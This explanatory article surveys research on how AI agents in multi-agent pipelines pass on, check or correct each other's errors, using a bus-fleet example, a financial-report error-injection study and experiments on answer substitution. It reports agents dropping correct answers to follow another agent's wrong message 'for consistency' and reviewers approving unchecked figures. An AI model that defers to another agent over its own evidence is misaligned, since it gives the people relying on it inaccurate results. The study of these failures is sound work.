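# When an AI agent should distrust and check what another agent hands it

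## How agents pass work to one another, and why trust becomes a question

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a program that runs code. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe the steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through one of its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. One agent can often do a whole job, but developers divide many jobs among several agents because the parts need different instructions or tools, can run side by side, or would together fill one agent's working memory.

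In a pipeline, each agent works on what the previous one produced. The upstream agent sends an output, the downstream agent receives it, and the handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes the other's input. Mistakes pass through handoffs as easily as good work does, and a mistake from an early stage can appear in the final report as an established fact. The downstream agent therefore has to decide how far to trust what it receives and when checking is worth the effort, as people do when they rely on someone else's word.

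### A chain of four agents

Suppose a city wants a report on whether electric buses could replace its diesel fleet. A researcher agent collects facts, an analyst agent does the calculations, a writer agent drafts the report and a reviewer agent reads the draft before it goes out. No bus in the city drives more than 350 kilometres a day. The researcher finds a manufacturer's brochure that gives a range of 400 kilometres per charge, and a news item about a winter trial in which the same bus had a range of 260. It tries to open the trial's own report but fails, so it uses the brochure's figure and writes "Range: 400 km."

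The analyst compares 400 with 350 and concludes that every bus can finish its day on one charge. The writer reports that the city therefore doesn't need to build charging stations along the routes. The reviewer approves the draft because the prose is clear and the conclusion follows from the analysis.

Three of the four agents did their own job correctly. But the first agent passed on only one short line, which left out the brochure, the news item and the failed attempt to open the trial report. By the last handoff, even the number was missing from the draft, so a reviewer could not check the range.

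Real systems often work this way. The manual for Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), sketches a research pipeline with a planner, a searcher and a writer. According to UK AISI's *Multi Agent* page, a developer can let an agent join the conversation and see the full message history, or use it as a tool that sees a single piece of input text and returns only its last message. Anthropic documents a similar arrangement for subagents, the helpers that its Claude models start. The parent gives the subagent one written prompt and gets back only its final message. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a four-agent financial pipeline in which each agent received only its predecessor's text, without sources or confidence scores.

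Some of this loss is deliberate. Anthropic lists as a benefit that a subagent can read dozens of files without adding their contents to the main conversation. Developers can choose to send more. Anthropic offers a "fork", a subagent that starts with a copy of the whole conversation, and OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* guide mentions handoffs that carry structured data or a filtered history. (OpenAI uses "handoff" only when control of the conversation moves to another agent. Here it also covers a helper that reports back.) But dividing the work saves little if the receiver has to read everything the sender read, so most designs use a summary of some kind.

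### What a summary drops, and what it changes

*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) describes a handoff as replacing an agent's experience with a short text. The agent compresses what it has learned, and its successor continues from the text. The same happens within a single long run when an agent summarises its own history to make room in its context. From the second handoff on, an agent may be summarising a summary, without having seen the evidence behind the part it copies.

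The missing information can be as small as a field name. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which one agent asked a coding agent to write a contract-review program. The contract would arrive in a data field called "file_data", but the first agent specified only that the text was whatever the input contained. The coding agent guessed other names, and the finished program never read the contract.

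A summary can also keep a requirement but make it sound optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reviewer that finds a security approval missing, which means a document must not go out yet. The handoff still mentions the approval but calls it a formality to complete afterwards. The next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. Searching the handoff for the word "approval" would not reveal the problem, because the word is still there.

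Doubt is especially easy to lose because the next stage usually needs a single number, search query or plan. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that an agent that barely preferred one option can send exactly the same message as an agent that was sure of it. Attaching a confidence score helps only if the receiver knows what the score refers to, and *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that the score may be passed on without that information. If the researcher adds "90% confident", meaning that it copied the brochure correctly, the analyst may take this as a 90% chance that the buses will run 400 kilometres in January.

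Shi and colleagues call the result confidence laundering, in which a fragile decision comes out as a clean, well-formed object and gets more trust than it should. More generally, laundering means passing a weakly supported claim through a stage that adds no evidence but makes the claim look well supported. The bus analyst did this when it presented a brochure figure as a finding, even though its arithmetic was correct.

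### Why errors of meaning get through

Software engineers have good tools for checking what passes between programs. They write a schema, which specifies the fields a message must contain and the kind of value each must hold, and ordinary code rejects any message that breaks it. A schema for the bus data might require a field giving the range in kilometres as a positive number, so "about four hundred" or an empty field would be rejected.

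Both 400 and 260 would pass a check of the message's form, which requires only the message and the rule. Checking its meaning requires something to compare it with, such as the trial report, a second measurement or knowledge of how batteries behave in the cold, and the handoff usually omits these. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide promises that outputs will adhere to the schema, which concerns their form. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) calls using such constraints "a validity change, not a reliability change".

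Omissions go unnoticed for the same reason. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes a message that follows every rule of format and length from one that contains the facts its reader needs to make a decision. A schema can require a field for winter range only if whoever wrote it thought of winter. A tidy message may even do some harm because, as Shi and colleagues note, a structured field "appears validated" to whatever reads it next.

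### The arithmetic of long chains

The usual estimate of how errors add up comes from reliability engineering. Lusser's law states that when components work one after another and fail independently, the chance that the whole succeeds is the product of the separate chances. If *n* agents are each correct with probability *p*, then

P(all correct) = *p*ⁿ.

An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly gives the example of agents that are each right 98% of the time. Three in a row are all right 94.1% of the time, five 90.4% and ten 81.7%. With ten agents, nearly one run in five contains an error, although each agent errs only once in fifty tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that at 99% per step, the chance of a flawless run drops below one half at 69 steps.

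The formula is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because it relies on two assumptions. One is that the agents' errors are independent. Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, may make the same mistakes. Errors are called correlated when agents make them together more often than independent agents would. If all ten agents fail on exactly the same 2% of jobs, the whole chain succeeds 98% of the time, just like one agent. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) states the general result that when errors are positively associated, the chance that no agent fails is at least the product of their individual success rates. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test built on long sequences of software calls, suggests one source of such dependence, which is that an agent able to handle the early part of a task tends to be able to handle the later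 part too.

Identical agents tend to make the same mistakes, so multiplying their individual success rates underestimates the chance that a chain of them finishes without an error. But this correlation also makes the final review less reliable than it looks, because a reviewer with the researcher's blind spots will approve the researcher's mistakes.

The other assumption is that no later stage corrects an error or makes it worse. Later stages can do both. An analyst might notice that 400 kilometres is a lot for a city bus and go back to check. If errors are independent and later agents can sometimes make up for earlier ones, the formula gives only an upper limit on how often the chain fails. The formula also can't represent an error getting worse, because it counts each stage as either right or wrong. A wrong range in a table is a small defect and a fleet bought without charging stations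 is a large one, yet the analyst and the writer turned the first into the second while each handling its input correctly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* therefore replaces the single *p* with separate rates for how often errors enter a run, how often the run recovers from them, and how often uncorrected errors turn into failure. In that model, survival over a long run depends mainly on recovery, which requires some stage to detect the error.

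### Three questions for the receiver

A downstream agent, or the engineer who designs it, can ask where a claim came from, whether it is true, and whether the agent that sent it is reliable. People treat these as one question in ordinary speech, but each needs different evidence, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to another.

Answering the question of origin requires provenance, a record of where a claim came from, what supports it and who has altered it. With provenance, the analyst would have seen the word "brochure" and might have hesitated. But an accurate record doesn't make a claim true, because a figure copied faithfully from a real page may have been wrong on that page.

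To check whether a message is true, the receiving agent needs evidence from outside the message. This can be easy, as when the upstream agent claims that a program runs and the receiver can run it, but it can also mean redoing the upstream agent's work.

A receiving agent can judge a sender's reliability by its track record, which is easy to consult once somebody has collected it. But the record describes the sender's work in general and may mislead about a particular claim. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an accuracy score does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A receiver can work around predictable failures by checking those tasks, but when failures are random it cannot tell which tasks to check.

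Philosophers and psychologists studied these problems in people long before language models existed. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. For an AI agent, epistemic vigilance is the ability to judge which sources and claims to accept, rejecting bad information without rejecting good. Accepting good information matters as much as rejecting bad, because an agent that rejects everything avoids being fooled but learns nothing from other agents.

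Sperber and colleagues separate vigilance towards the source (whom to believe) from vigilance towards the content (what to believe). Judging content mostly means testing whether a new claim fits with what the hearer already believes. When a trusted source contradicts a firm belief, the hearer has to either trust the source less or drop the belief, and it may not be obvious which. An analyst agent whose model has learned a lot about batteries and cold weather faces this choice when the researcher sends it "400 km".

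Pipelines make it harder to judge the source of a figure because there are two sources, the brochure where it originated and the researcher that relayed it. Sperber and colleagues note that even if everyone in a chain has good reasons to trust the person before them, those reasons are never error-proof, so confidence in the original source should fall as the chain grows longer. In a pipeline that passes only text, the last agent may not know how long the chain was. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) describe the same dependence on testimony when people consult agents that in turn consult other agents. They want trust to rest on demonstrated competence and on claims that others can test, supported by technical records of provenance.

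### Honest error and deception

Sperber and colleagues argue that a good informant must be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Honest error is a failure of competence, while deception is a failure of benevolence. Deception calls for different defences because a deceiver, unlike someone who makes an honest mistake, can choose the falsehood most likely to pass the reviewer's check and forge evidence to support it.

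Sperber and colleagues regard deception as the main reason humans need vigilance at all. They are less sure that incompetence alone calls for it. They reason that other people are wrong no more often than we are and know things we do not, so even blind reliance on their competence should benefit us. Whether some vigilance would be better depends on how much effort it takes and how reliable it is. Most pipelines mainly face incompetence, because one company typically runs all the agents towards one goal and the ordinary danger is a mistake. Deception can still enter from outside, since an honest researcher agent can pick up a planted falsehood from a web page and relay it in good faith.

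### Why neither blanket policy works

If agents trust everything they receive, errors stay in the pipeline, and each further stage can make them harder to recognise. The natural remedy is a gate, a check at a handoff that can flag, correct or block an output before the next agent uses it. According to O'Reilly's article, a gate that catches and repairs a share *v* of a stage's errors raises the chance of a correct output from *p* to *p* + (1 − *p*)*v*. With *p* at 98% and *v* at 90%, that chance rises to 99.8% for each stage, and the chance that ten stages in a row are all correct rises from 81.7% to 98.0%.

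Putting a gate at every handoff can make the results worse. The 90% repair rate is an assumption, and the article's first recommendation, enforcing schemas, would not have caught the error in the bus report. The formula also has no term for correct outputs that the gate spoils. Suppose the gate repairs nine errors in ten but also wrongly "corrects" one good output in fifty. Because most outputs are good to begin with, it spoils more of them (1.96% of all outputs) than it repairs (1.8%). Each stage ends up at 97.8% accuracy, slightly below the 98% it would have without a gate, and the operator has also paid for the checking. Any rule for when to check therefore has to weigh the errors a gate would repair against the correct outputs it would spoil.

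Checking everything has other drawbacks. A thorough check of meaning can amount to doing the job twice, and the checker is usually another agent, so the recipient must also decide whether to trust its verdict. Sperber and colleagues similarly argue that fitting trust to each speaker, topic and occasion takes people mental effort, and that people often fall back on general impressions. They still think trust depends on vigilance, which they describe as the opposite of blind trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians keep a low-level watch on one another and pay closer attention only when somebody seems careless or aggressive.

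An agent could do something similar if it had a usable signal of when to look harder. Rabanser and colleagues describe one candidate, calibration. When an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Whoever uses an answer can then decide whether to act on it, verify it or defer to someone else. Poor calibration leads to too much trust or needless deferral. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the size of a risk does not by itself determine what to do about it. A 2% chance of error is acceptable in the bus's seat count but probably too high in the range figure, because the decision about charging stations depends on it.

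## A false figure passed through four agents into a financial report

Suppose a researcher agent reads Boeing's accounts and reports that the company's cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Prabhjot Singh and Bhushan Pawar trace this mistake through three more agents. An analyst agent calculates that costs rose 8.3% from the year before. A writer agent reports that Boeing "faced significant cost headwinds" and attributes them to supply chain disruptions. A reviewer agent, which has no source documents and can check only whether the report is internally consistent, approves it as a well-structured analysis.

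By then the report also has the direction of the change in costs wrong and explains an increase that never happened. If costs rose by 8.3% to $71.2 billion, they were $65.7 billion the year before, so the true figure of $63.1 billion would be a fall of about 4%. Someone who corrected the total in the final draft would still have to redo the comparison and delete the explanation.

The Boeing case is only an illustration. Singh and Pawar also built the pipeline and ran it with hundreds of deliberate errors to measure how many reached the final report and where a check would stop them.

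### Inserting errors and trying to find them

The questions came from FinanceBench, a set of 150 expert-answered questions about real company filings. Ten had no number to alter, which left 140. After the researcher agent extracted its figures, a program changed two or three of them per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. Each later agent received only the previous agent's text. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

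Two detectors then examined the output of every stage. One was a model judge, the larger GPT-4o, instructed to flag suspicious claims as a forensic auditor would. It did not have the true figures. The other was a reference checker, an ordinary program that compared the numbers in the text with FinanceBench's answers and evidence. It also had the researcher's text from before the errors were added.

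| Output examined | Model judge | Reference checker | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The judge's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points along the chain. More than half of the drop came at the first handoff, where figures from a filing became calculations. The reviewer made little difference because it mostly edits.

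Singh and Pawar tested whether a better model would solve the problem by giving the first-stage judge's job to four other models. The weakest, Llama 3 70B, found 51.4% of the errors, and the strongest, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. Altered percentages were easy to spot, but every model missed at least one in seven of the altered dollar amounts, since a large company could plausibly have spent either sum. Singh and Pawar conclude that a model judging by plausibility alone will always miss some errors, however capable it is. That seems right for errors of this kind. But a judge that flagged every number would find 100% of the errors, and they don't report how often the judges flagged correct figures.

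Singh and Pawar call the final state of an error "invisible" and say that 23.7% of the errors survived undetected in the final report. But the last row of the table shows that a simple number-matching program still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, slightly more than in the writer's. Many of the errors were therefore hard to see only for a reader without the filing.

Some of the 82 errors that neither detector flagged at the end may not have reached the final report. In a later run of the pipeline with no checks, nearly 40% of the wrong figures had disappeared by the final report because later agents left them out. Leaving out a wrong figure doesn't always make the report right, since a writer can drop the $71.2 billion and keep the 8.3%.

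### A gate at every handoff

For the main experiment, Singh and Pawar rebuilt the pipeline with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and ran it in three versions. One had no checks, and another had a single check after the reviewer. The third had a gate at each of the three handoffs, which compared the numbers with reference values and attached a note for the next agent listing the wrong figures and their replacements.

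| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate of inserted errors | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no inserted error left | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The drop from 58.4% to 16.2% is very large, and Singh and Pawar draw a strong conclusion from it: "When you verify matters more than whether you verify." They say the versions differ only in where the check is placed.

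But they also differ because the check at the end could detect errors but not correct them, since no agent came after it to act on what it found. It was therefore bound to leave about as many errors as no check, and the 2.3-point difference between the two is presumably chance variation between runs. A fair test of placement would have let the end check send the report back for repair. Such a check might have done quite well, since the reference checker could still find two-thirds of the errors at the last stage of the earlier pipeline.

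The same reasoning applies to the drop in quality. Singh and Pawar compare the gated reports, which scored 3.93, with the end-checked reports, which scored 4.44, and attribute the difference of 0.51 to the gates. But an end check that changes nothing can't have improved the reports, so the 0.28 by which the end-checked reports outscored the unchecked ones also looks like noise. The gated reports scored 0.23 below the unchecked ones, which is a smaller difference than that.

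Some cost is still likely, because Singh and Pawar found a cause for it. The gates caught 266 errors, and in 87 of those cases the later agents removed the wrong figure without carrying the right one forward, which left a hole in the report. The evaluator that scored quality had no access to the true figures, so it would mark down a report with a hole and reward a fluent one built on $71.2 billion. (The correction rate needs a discount as well. It was 26.6% with no gates at all, so correct figures sometimes reached the final report by another route.)

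Agents do worse when they have to work out the right answer themselves. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that revised their answers on mathematics and science tests after a debate or a second look. When a model changed an answer, the new one was wrong in 53–94% of cases, depending on the model and the test. Models mostly replaced one wrong answer with another and rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. A gate that reports only that something looks doubtful therefore still leaves the agent with the difficult task of finding the right answer.

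The gates in the financial pipeline avoided this difficulty because they compared each figure with a list of correct values. Unsurprisingly, only one of their 266 interventions contradicted a correct value. A company with such a list would have little need for a researcher agent to extract the figures, so the 16.2% is best read as what early correction can achieve with a nearly perfect checker. A real gate would have to look up the figures in the filing, which is easier if each claim comes with its evidence, or judge whether they are plausible and accept the judge's misses and false alarms.

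### What the escape formula leaves out

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting survival in other pipelines. They define the escape probability at each handoff as the share of errors that its gate does not flag. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7%, so the escape probabilities are 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives the chance that an error gets past all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

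The measured survival rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to numbers that changed format on the way, such as "$71.2 billion" becoming "71.2B", which the matching program could miss.

That explanation undermines the multiplication, which is valid only if each gate is as likely to catch the errors that earlier gates missed as it is to catch any others. If that were true, the three gates together would have caught about 89% of the errors, but they caught 76.9%, barely more than the gate after the researcher caught alone. That gate missed 85 errors. The formula predicts that the gate after the analyst would catch about 44 of them, but the two later gates together caught five. All three gates ran the same matching program against the same kind of reference values, so a format that made one gate miss an error tended to make the others miss it too.

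The formula also doesn't account for errors that disappear on their own. The gates missed 23.1% of the errors, and without gates 60.7% of errors survive. If the missed errors survived at that rate and all the caught ones disappeared, 14.0% of errors would survive. This rough estimate is closer to the measured 16.2% than the formula's, and it doesn't assume the gates are independent.

The 89.3% figure is also misleading because Singh and Pawar calculated it from all 346 errors. With the earlier gates at work, only 24.6% of the wrong figures were still in the writer's text, so the figure doesn't show, as they conclude, that nearly 90% of errors are unrecoverable once they are embedded in prose. If the errors that the last gate flagged were all among these, it caught about 43% of them. The same calculation gives about 78% for the gate after the researcher and 74% for the gate after the analyst.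 Rewriting does make errors harder to find, but the share caught falls much less than the escape probabilities suggest.

Singh and Pawar recommend adding checks at the first handoff before any other. The gate there found nearly every error that any gate found, flagging 75.4% of the total, but 70.2% of the wrong figures still appeared in the analyst's output. The share of wrong figures that remained fell most, to 24.6%, after the gate between the analyst and the writer, which mostly flagged the same errors again. They never ran the pipeline with only the first gate, so their results can't show whether one warning would have been enough.

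Some of the surviving figures may also have done no harm. The survival rate counts any appearance of a wrong number in the text, so an analyst that writes "corrected from $71.2 billion" would count as passing the error on. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. In its experiment, three agents planned a trip, and one of them was given the wrong destination. When every agent could read its teammates' messages, the rate of hallucinations (false statements by the agents) appeared to rise from 28.9% to 55.4%.

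Rodrigues then had three models from different companies label whether the agent asserted each wrong value or reported a teammate as saying it. The rise in errors disappeared when only asserted values were counted. Of 50 messages by teammates exposed to the wrong destination, 49 attributed it to another agent or source, often to dispute it. No human has yet checked the labels, and the agents' instructions had asked them to point out discrepancies. Still, Rodrigues withdrew an earlier claim that sharing messages spreads errors. Any survival rate based on matching numbers needs the same caution, because it can count messages that only report an error.

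### Chains that reduce their own errors

Other experiments found that chains of agents can improve on what they receive. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents in a row write about topics such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. They scored each text from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning that reference facts gave its claims less support. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, so the final text contained less unsupported material.

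To see why, Jamshidi and colleagues traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. In 15.2% of the changes, the agent deleted a claim or overcorrected one that had been right. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the chain, so part of the improvement came from agents saying less.

Another part came from which agent wrote last. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went last in the main three-agent runs, so the effects of position and model are mixed together. When Jamshidi and colleagues varied the order, the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. Even 0.338, the worst of these scores, was better than a single agent's 0.417, so the chain probably did help.

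These chains corrected errors while the financial pipeline passed so many on, probably because their later agents had more to check against. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers, and a language model's training already covers a good deal about photosynthesis. Singh and Pawar's analyst had only the researcher's text, and it could not have worked out from general business knowledge that Boeing's costs were $63.1 billion.

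Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, tested this explanation directly. They built a four-stage pipeline for arithmetic word problems and planted a wrong answer in the output of the first stage. When each later stage saw only its predecessor's message, three of the four models they tested kept just 23–37% of the accuracy they had without the error. When the later stages could also read the original problem, the same models kept about 70%. (The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so badly without any planted error that the error had no measurable cost.)

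Nearly all of the gain came from showing the problem to the stage right after the error. On one model this took about 60 extra tokens (words or parts of words) per question. The longer prompt did not itself cause the gain, which disappeared when Bu and colleagues replaced the problem's words with blanks. When they added an inspector agent, it raised accuracy by 36–61 points more if it could see the problem than if it could not. On two models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers. Singh and Pawar's reviewer was similarly limited because it had no filings.

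This result raises the question of why anyone should divide work among agents at all, if later stages do well only when they can see the original problem. No pipeline that Bu and colleagues tried on these problems reliably beat asking the model once. The problems were short, though, and the case for several agents is stronger when the source material is too long for one.

### When the shared source is wrong

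Going back to the original doesn't help if the original is false, and having several agents read it offers little protection. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran three models from the Qwen family in six arrangements of agents, including a chain, a debate and a parallel vote, on questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16–27 percentage points when they put an error into the input that all the agents shared, but by only about 2–4 points when they gave the same kind of error to one agent. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but it still lost 21–33 points when the shared input was wrong.

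Discussion among agents can be a weak safeguard against false information, even when only one of them has read it. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared debates among three agents with votes among three copies of the same model that did not confer. In each comparison, the same number of agents on both sides had read a misleading passage, and none intended to deceive. With one misinformed agent in three, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7–12 points worse, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded the others. Debate helped only when two or all three agents were misinformed. It then beat the vote by up to 24 points, though one of the three models tested benefited on only some of the tasks.

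Becker and colleagues also have evidence on timing that doesn't depend on a checker having the answers. They added a verifier that listed unsupported claims just before the agents voted. It changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. A one-sentence warning in the agents' instructions that the extra information might be unreliable recovered up to 18 points of accuracy when all the agents were misinformed, and didn't significantly lower accuracy when the passage was true. This fits Singh and Pawar's view that a check should come before the agents build on a mistake, although the warning and the verifier differ in more than timing.

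An error can also persist when the system already contains evidence against it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines naturally occurring failures, in which an error typically passed through five recorded steps before it showed. In 90% of the failed runs from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent directs several others, the record contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it.

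Natural errors can also begin at any stage, but all 346 of Singh and Pawar's errors began with the researcher, so a gate right after the researcher was bound to look the most worthwhile. In the Boeing report, the supply chain explanation first appeared in the writer's draft. The writer had made it up, so checking the researcher's figures could not have caught it.

Yu and colleagues developed REPA, a method for deciding where to intervene when errors can start anywhere. It runs the same question with and without an error and measures how much each agent's input and output change. It then combines these measurements along the connections between agents to predict how strongly an error will affect the final output. Across different errors and arrangements of agents, the predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured effects, compared with 0.47 for a prediction that ignored the steps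 in between.

They used a related measure to choose repairs. After disabling one agent's normal instructions, they restored the instructions of the one agent each method picked. Accuracy had fallen to 17%, and repairing the agent that REPA picked raised it to 31%, close to the undamaged system's 32%. This worked better than repairing the agent whose own output had changed most, because an agent's output can change a lot when the fault is in an earlier agent.

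## Experiments in which a wrong message replaces a right answer

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* that agents often don't fall back on their own evidence when another agent's message is wrong. Having that evidence therefore doesn't make it safe for an agent to read anything another agent sends, even though Bu and colleagues' pipelines coped much better with an early error when later agents could read the original problem.

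One question asks which of two film directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the United States. The evidence describes Wang as Hong Kong-born and gives Richter's birthplace as New Britain, Connecticut. On its own, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 answered Richter. It then received the same evidence with a message from another agent that had answered Wang. DeepSeek remarked that the other agent "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then answered Wang too, "for consistency".

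This is answer substitution, in which a receiver that would have answered correctly alone adopts the sender's specific wrong answer.

### Hiding, showing and reversing the message

The experiments use a single handoff. A sender, usually GPT-4o mini, works on a question and passes its reasoning and answer to a receiver. The receiver also gets enough evidence to answer the question, and it gives the final answer. The 750 questions come from five benchmarks. BIRD requires database queries, DROP tests reading comprehension, and HotpotQA, LBMusique and 2WikiMultihopQA require facts from several passages. Gong and colleagues tested each benchmark with five receivers from different companies (GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus), for a total of 25 settings.

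The experiments kept the receiver's evidence for each question fixed and changed only the message. The receiver saw either the original message or a blank placeholder. Some settings added a third condition, in which another model had rewritten the message to reverse its conclusion, turning a wrong answer into a right one or a right one into a wrong one. Each receiver also answered each question three times without a message, and the question counted as solvable for that receiver alone if it was right at least twice.

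Across the 25 settings, receivers could solve 2,667 questions alone, but they got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong when given the original message. The rate was highest for Kimi on BIRD, at 32%.

These percentages understate the effect of a wrong message because they include questions the sender answered correctly. The sender got 92 of the BIRD questions wrong. GPT-4o mini would have answered 17 of those 92 correctly without the message, but got 11 of the 17 wrong after receiving it.

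Gong and colleagues then audited 82 of the lost answers. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver's new answer matched the sender's wrong one. If the messages had merely confused the receiver, its errors would have varied, and even with only five plausible wrong answers per question, about 20% would have matched by chance.

The reversed messages confirm that receivers follow the conclusion they read. On HotpotQA, accuracy moved with the message in both directions:

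| | Message hidden | Original message | Reversed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender was right (100 questions) | 90.8% | 96.0% | 57.0% |
| Sender was wrong (100 questions) | 57.4% | 37.0% | 66.7% |

Reversing a message changes much of its reasoning as well as its answer. Gong and colleagues therefore took correct messages and edited only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it, so the rest of the reasoning continued to support the right answer. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek still abandoned 11–13% of their right answers on HotpotQA and about a quarter on LBMusique. Kimi abandoned only 5 of 132 across both benchmarks. On BIRD, the three receivers together abandoned one of 113 right answers, perhaps because a query has to fit the database regardless of the message's last line.

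Receivers seem to notice the relevant evidence even when they make these mistakes. Gong and colleagues asked models to reason step by step and collected 60 cases in which DeepSeek or Kimi still gave up a right answer. In nearly all of them, the model cited relevant evidence and then followed the message. For example, DeepSeek had evidence that Birmingham City beat Aston Villa in 2005 and again in 2010. When asked for the most recent win without seeing a message, it answered 2010. After reading a message with the answer 2005, it switched to 2005, quoting the evidence for that win and leaving out the later one. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these cases don't show whether the message replaced the evidence in its reasoning or outweighed it.

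### Ruling out other explanations

To test whether the receivers were deferring to a colleague, Gong and colleagues took 64 HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o mini could solve alone and the sender had got wrong, and changed only the description of the message. The label made little difference. GPT-4o mini lost 17 right answers when the message was attributed to "a teammate", 16 when it was attributed to "an unverified tool" and 18 when it had no label. With a placeholder instead of the message, it lost one. It still lost 16 when an added instruction said that the evidence takes precedence over the draft.

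The order of reading made little difference either. When the receiver had to answer from the evidence before it saw the message, it still switched to the sender's wrong answer afterwards. Seeing the message also had an effect beyond that of a second attempt, which might change some answers at random. In a comparison on BIRD with the same number of attempts in both conditions, GPT-4o mini lost 17 right answers when it saw the message and two when it didn't.

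Step-by-step reasoning was an unreliable defence. On HotpotQA it didn't significantly reduce substitution in any of the four models tested, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 15% to 32%. But it worked well against errors the experimenters had planted, cutting DeepSeek's rate from 45% to 9% and Kimi's from 15% to 1%. A sender's own mistakes are presumably more plausible than planted ones, so testing a defence only on planted errors would overstate how well it works.

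The remaining options go beyond prompts, such as training models against conformity or keeping advice out of the agent's own reasoning.

### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

Messages also corrected wrong answers. Without DROP, the published counts add up to 202 corrections among the 966 questions that receivers couldn't solve alone (21%) and 274 right answers lost among the 2,184 that they could (13%). Losses outnumbered corrections, despite the lower rate, because receivers started with more right answers than wrong ones.

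In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, read the answers of six simulated peers and then answer again. The models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers when the peers disagreed among themselves, and 62.9% when all six peers gave the same wrong answer. Unanimous correct peers had a smaller effect, raising the share of wrong answers that the models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5%.

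The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the divided peers gave the models some help towards the right answer. Three of them gave that answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one. With unanimous peers, the models abandoned 62.9% of right answers and corrected 51.5% of wrong ones, a gap of 11 points. Qwen2.5-7B almost always followed the group, switching 95.5% of the time when the group was wrong and 98.2% when it was right.

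Qu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the gap. The questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, and the simulated peers gave no reasons that might have helped the model see its mistake. Becker and colleagues' debates did include reasons, but still only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that began with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

When Qu and colleagues gave the models a general instruction to reflect before giving a final answer, the models changed their answers less often. They abandoned fewer right answers when all their peers were wrong (41.2%, down from 63.9%), but also accepted fewer corrections when all their peers were right (33.4%, down from 52.7%). Titles such as "team leader" made models follow a peer more often, whether the peer was right or wrong. Gong and colleagues found no effect from labels, but they didn't test labels that implied rank.

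### Why extra information should not hurt

In theory, a message that is free to read should never make a rational receiver worse off on average. The idea goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, whose *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) studied when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every decision. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) gives the usual argument that extra information can't hurt a single decision maker because a free observation "can always be ignored". Economists call this free disposal.

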